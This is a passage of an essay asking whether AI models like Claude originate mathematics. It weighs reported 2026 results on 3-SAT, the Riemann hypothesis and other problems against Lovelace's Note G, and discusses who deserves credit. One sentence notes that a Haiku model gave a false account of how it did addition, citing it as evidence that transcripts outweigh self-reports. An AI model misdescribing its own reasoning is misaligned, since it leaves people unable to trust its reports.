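OpenAI came close to doing this with other problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company asked one model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt telling it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The successful attempts used an average of three hours' worth of computing. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them. The published manuscripts covered 90 of the problems on a list of the 500 most important open ones in mathematics.

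These results are good evidence that a model can find proofs without a mathematician steering it. They also show that it often can't. If each manuscript settled one problem, more than four-fifths of the problems remained unsolved. The most celebrated result in the collection, the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was among the few that took more than one prompt, so it is not the best example of a model working alone.

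### New truths and new methods

Machines have clearly reached truths that nobody knew. This is the easiest sense of "originate" to satisfy, since the Analytical Engine could have calculated a Bernoulli number that nobody knew. But people had to work out the Engine's method for it, whereas Claude worked out the method itself in the case of 3-SAT.

The model can't have recalled the whole algorithm, because nobody had published such an algorithm, but it may have found most of the parts in its training text. A critic might therefore say that it was only recombining what it had read. The timing gives this objection some support, because two companies' models refuted the same hypothesis in the same month with different algorithms, which suggests that published work had brought a refutation within reach. But Newton and Leibniz both developed the calculus in the seventeenth century from others' published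 work, and nobody concludes from this that they originated nothing.

The results also went beyond what the makers foresaw. Mowshowitz reports that 35 days before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that one might come in 2050. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05%. As with Turing's surprises about voltages, a bad forecast may reveal more about the forecaster than about the machine. The work itself provides better evidence. Alpöge had guided Claude to the right situation, but he wrote that what it did next left him in awe, and he gave the √X as one of tens of examples.

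### Choosing the problem

People chose nearly all of these problems. Riemann posed his in 1859, and OpenAI gave its model a list. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebraic geometry. Alpöge's colleague Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to him, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

One partial exception came in August 2026, when a man named Jarred, who was not a mathematician, set Claude a task involving the Riemann zeta function, the function in the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that his input was mostly limited to messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude found a new result that he had not asked for, had other copies of itself look for counterexamples, checked 54 papers to see whether the result had already been published, and then offered to write it up. Nobody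 had chosen that result as a goal, though it came out of a task that Jarred had chosen.

Majdoddin wrote his paper on the 3-SAT algorithm with Claude. He says the research questions were his and that he also made "the choice among the directions proposed", so he was partly selecting from the models' suggestions.

The record is weakest if "originate" means posing problems, but this matters less than critics may think. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's last theorem, and a student who solves a problem set by a supervisor has still solved it. Posing a good problem is a separate achievement, which is why the Riemann hypothesis will keep its name whoever proves it. A machine that only solves problems could originate many proofs but no research programme. Choosing what to work on requires judging which problems are within reach, and Claude's forecast of 0.05% suggests that this is one obstacle,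 although human forecasters also did badly here.

### Who deserves the credit

Mathematicians have not agreed on how to credit such work. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, a paper that builds on the 3-SAT results, lists "Claude (Anthropic)" as the author of one refutation and the company OpenAI as the author of the other. In a note on AI assistance, the paper acknowledges help from OpenAI's Codex with parts of its own mathematical arguments.

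Anthropic went further with its proof of Valiant's conjecture, which says that a certain calculation on tables of numbers cannot be done efficiently. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the 70-page paper credits an internal Claude model as its author. When the company released the proof, the proof-checking software Lean had checked it, but no human mathematician had.

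The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that its rules date from "a pre-AI era", and according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) it has not decided whether to pay Alpöge. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz credited Alpöge's guidance, while Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand.

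Credit is hard to assign partly because it covers several things. A prize rewards someone, and authorship also makes someone answerable for mistakes. Majdoddin takes full responsibility for a paper whose proofs Claude models searched for and developed. He can do that without having thought of every step. Claude can't be answerable in the same way, but that doesn't show that the steps were his.

Block's rule that the credit for a pun goes to whoever thought of it is more useful for deciding whose idea something was. Nobody at Anthropic had thought of the 3-SAT algorithm, so under this rule nobody there gets credit for the idea, though the engineers deserve praise for building the system that found it. Alpöge and Claude share the credit for the Riemann proof, because Alpöge brought the two ideas together and Claude did much of the work that followed.

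The rule works only if people know what went into the machine. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how hard that can be to establish. The programmer Simon Willison summarises the complaint. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, when they made a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. They then learned that a team at OpenAI was working on a related problem with a similar approach. OpenAI announced its solution in September. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his sessions.

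If it had, the model may have passed on an idea that he and Alpöge had already reached; otherwise, the two groups may have reached the same idea independently. The published proof would look the same in both cases, so the answer has to come from OpenAI's training records, which outsiders can't inspect.

The mathematician Johannes Schmitt tried to keep a better record by labelling every paragraph of a 2025 paper as the work of a person or an AI and linking to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* points out that this is laborious, and that the division between human and AI work is still unclear because people write the prompts and select and correct the output. But transcripts are better evidence than the model's later account of how it had the idea, which can be wrong, as Haiku's false account of its own addition shows.

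Impagliazzo told AFP that he would have preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process", which he considers often more valuable than the solution. His complaint is reasonable, but it concerns what other people can learn from a discovery. A mathematician can originate an idea without being able to say where it came from.

### Note G as a limit on all machines

Lovelace was describing one engine, Babbage's, which was designed to work from steps that people had to supply. None of these results shows that she was wrong about that engine. If Note G is read as a limit on every machine, however, the results contradict parts of it.

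Machine discoveries most clearly contradict Lovelace's claim that the Engine had no power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths", by which she meant that it could not reach such a truth before people supplied it. The 3-SAT algorithm is a better counterexample than the Riemann proof, because mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true and lacked only a proof, whereas many researchers had built their work on a hypothesis that the 3-SAT algorithm refuted. A few researchers, including Ryan Williams of MIT, had doubted that hypothesis, but they had no algorithm to refute it.

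The results also contradict Lovelace's remark that the machine's role is to make available "what we are already acquainted with". A generous reading of the remark allows new answers as long as people know the methods, but according to Majdoddin's analysis, Claude's method of calculating the sums was also new.

Machine discoveries don't contradict the statement that the Engine can do whatever we know how to order it to do, because that statement sets no limit on what the Engine can do. The later version, that it can do only what we know how to order it to do, is false if knowing how to order a result means knowing the steps. OpenAI ordered a solution in its prompt without giving any steps. Someone can still defend the later version by counting the prompt and the training as knowing how, but then, as with Turing's self-altering machine, it rules nothing out.

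"Originate" is harder to judge. In the stronger sense of producing a result of one's own, the 3-SAT algorithm is a good candidate, because nobody already had it to give to the machine. A critic can resist this conclusion only by adding a further requirement, such as that the machine choose its own problems or care about the answer. Requiring it to choose its own problems would disqualify a good deal of human mathematics. Requiring it to care about the answer concerns what the machine is like inside, rather than where the result came from.

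No proof can establish that the machine has experiences. Lean checks that each line follows from earlier ones, and it would accept the same lines whether Claude found them exciting or felt nothing. Likewise, no number of theorems would resolve Block's doubt about the robot with people in its head. When Alpöge wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled", he was praising its mathematics. Anthropic's remark that encouragement seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism sounds more like evidence of an inner life, but a model could have learned from human writing that people often try again after a kind word, and could follow that pattern without feeling encouraged.
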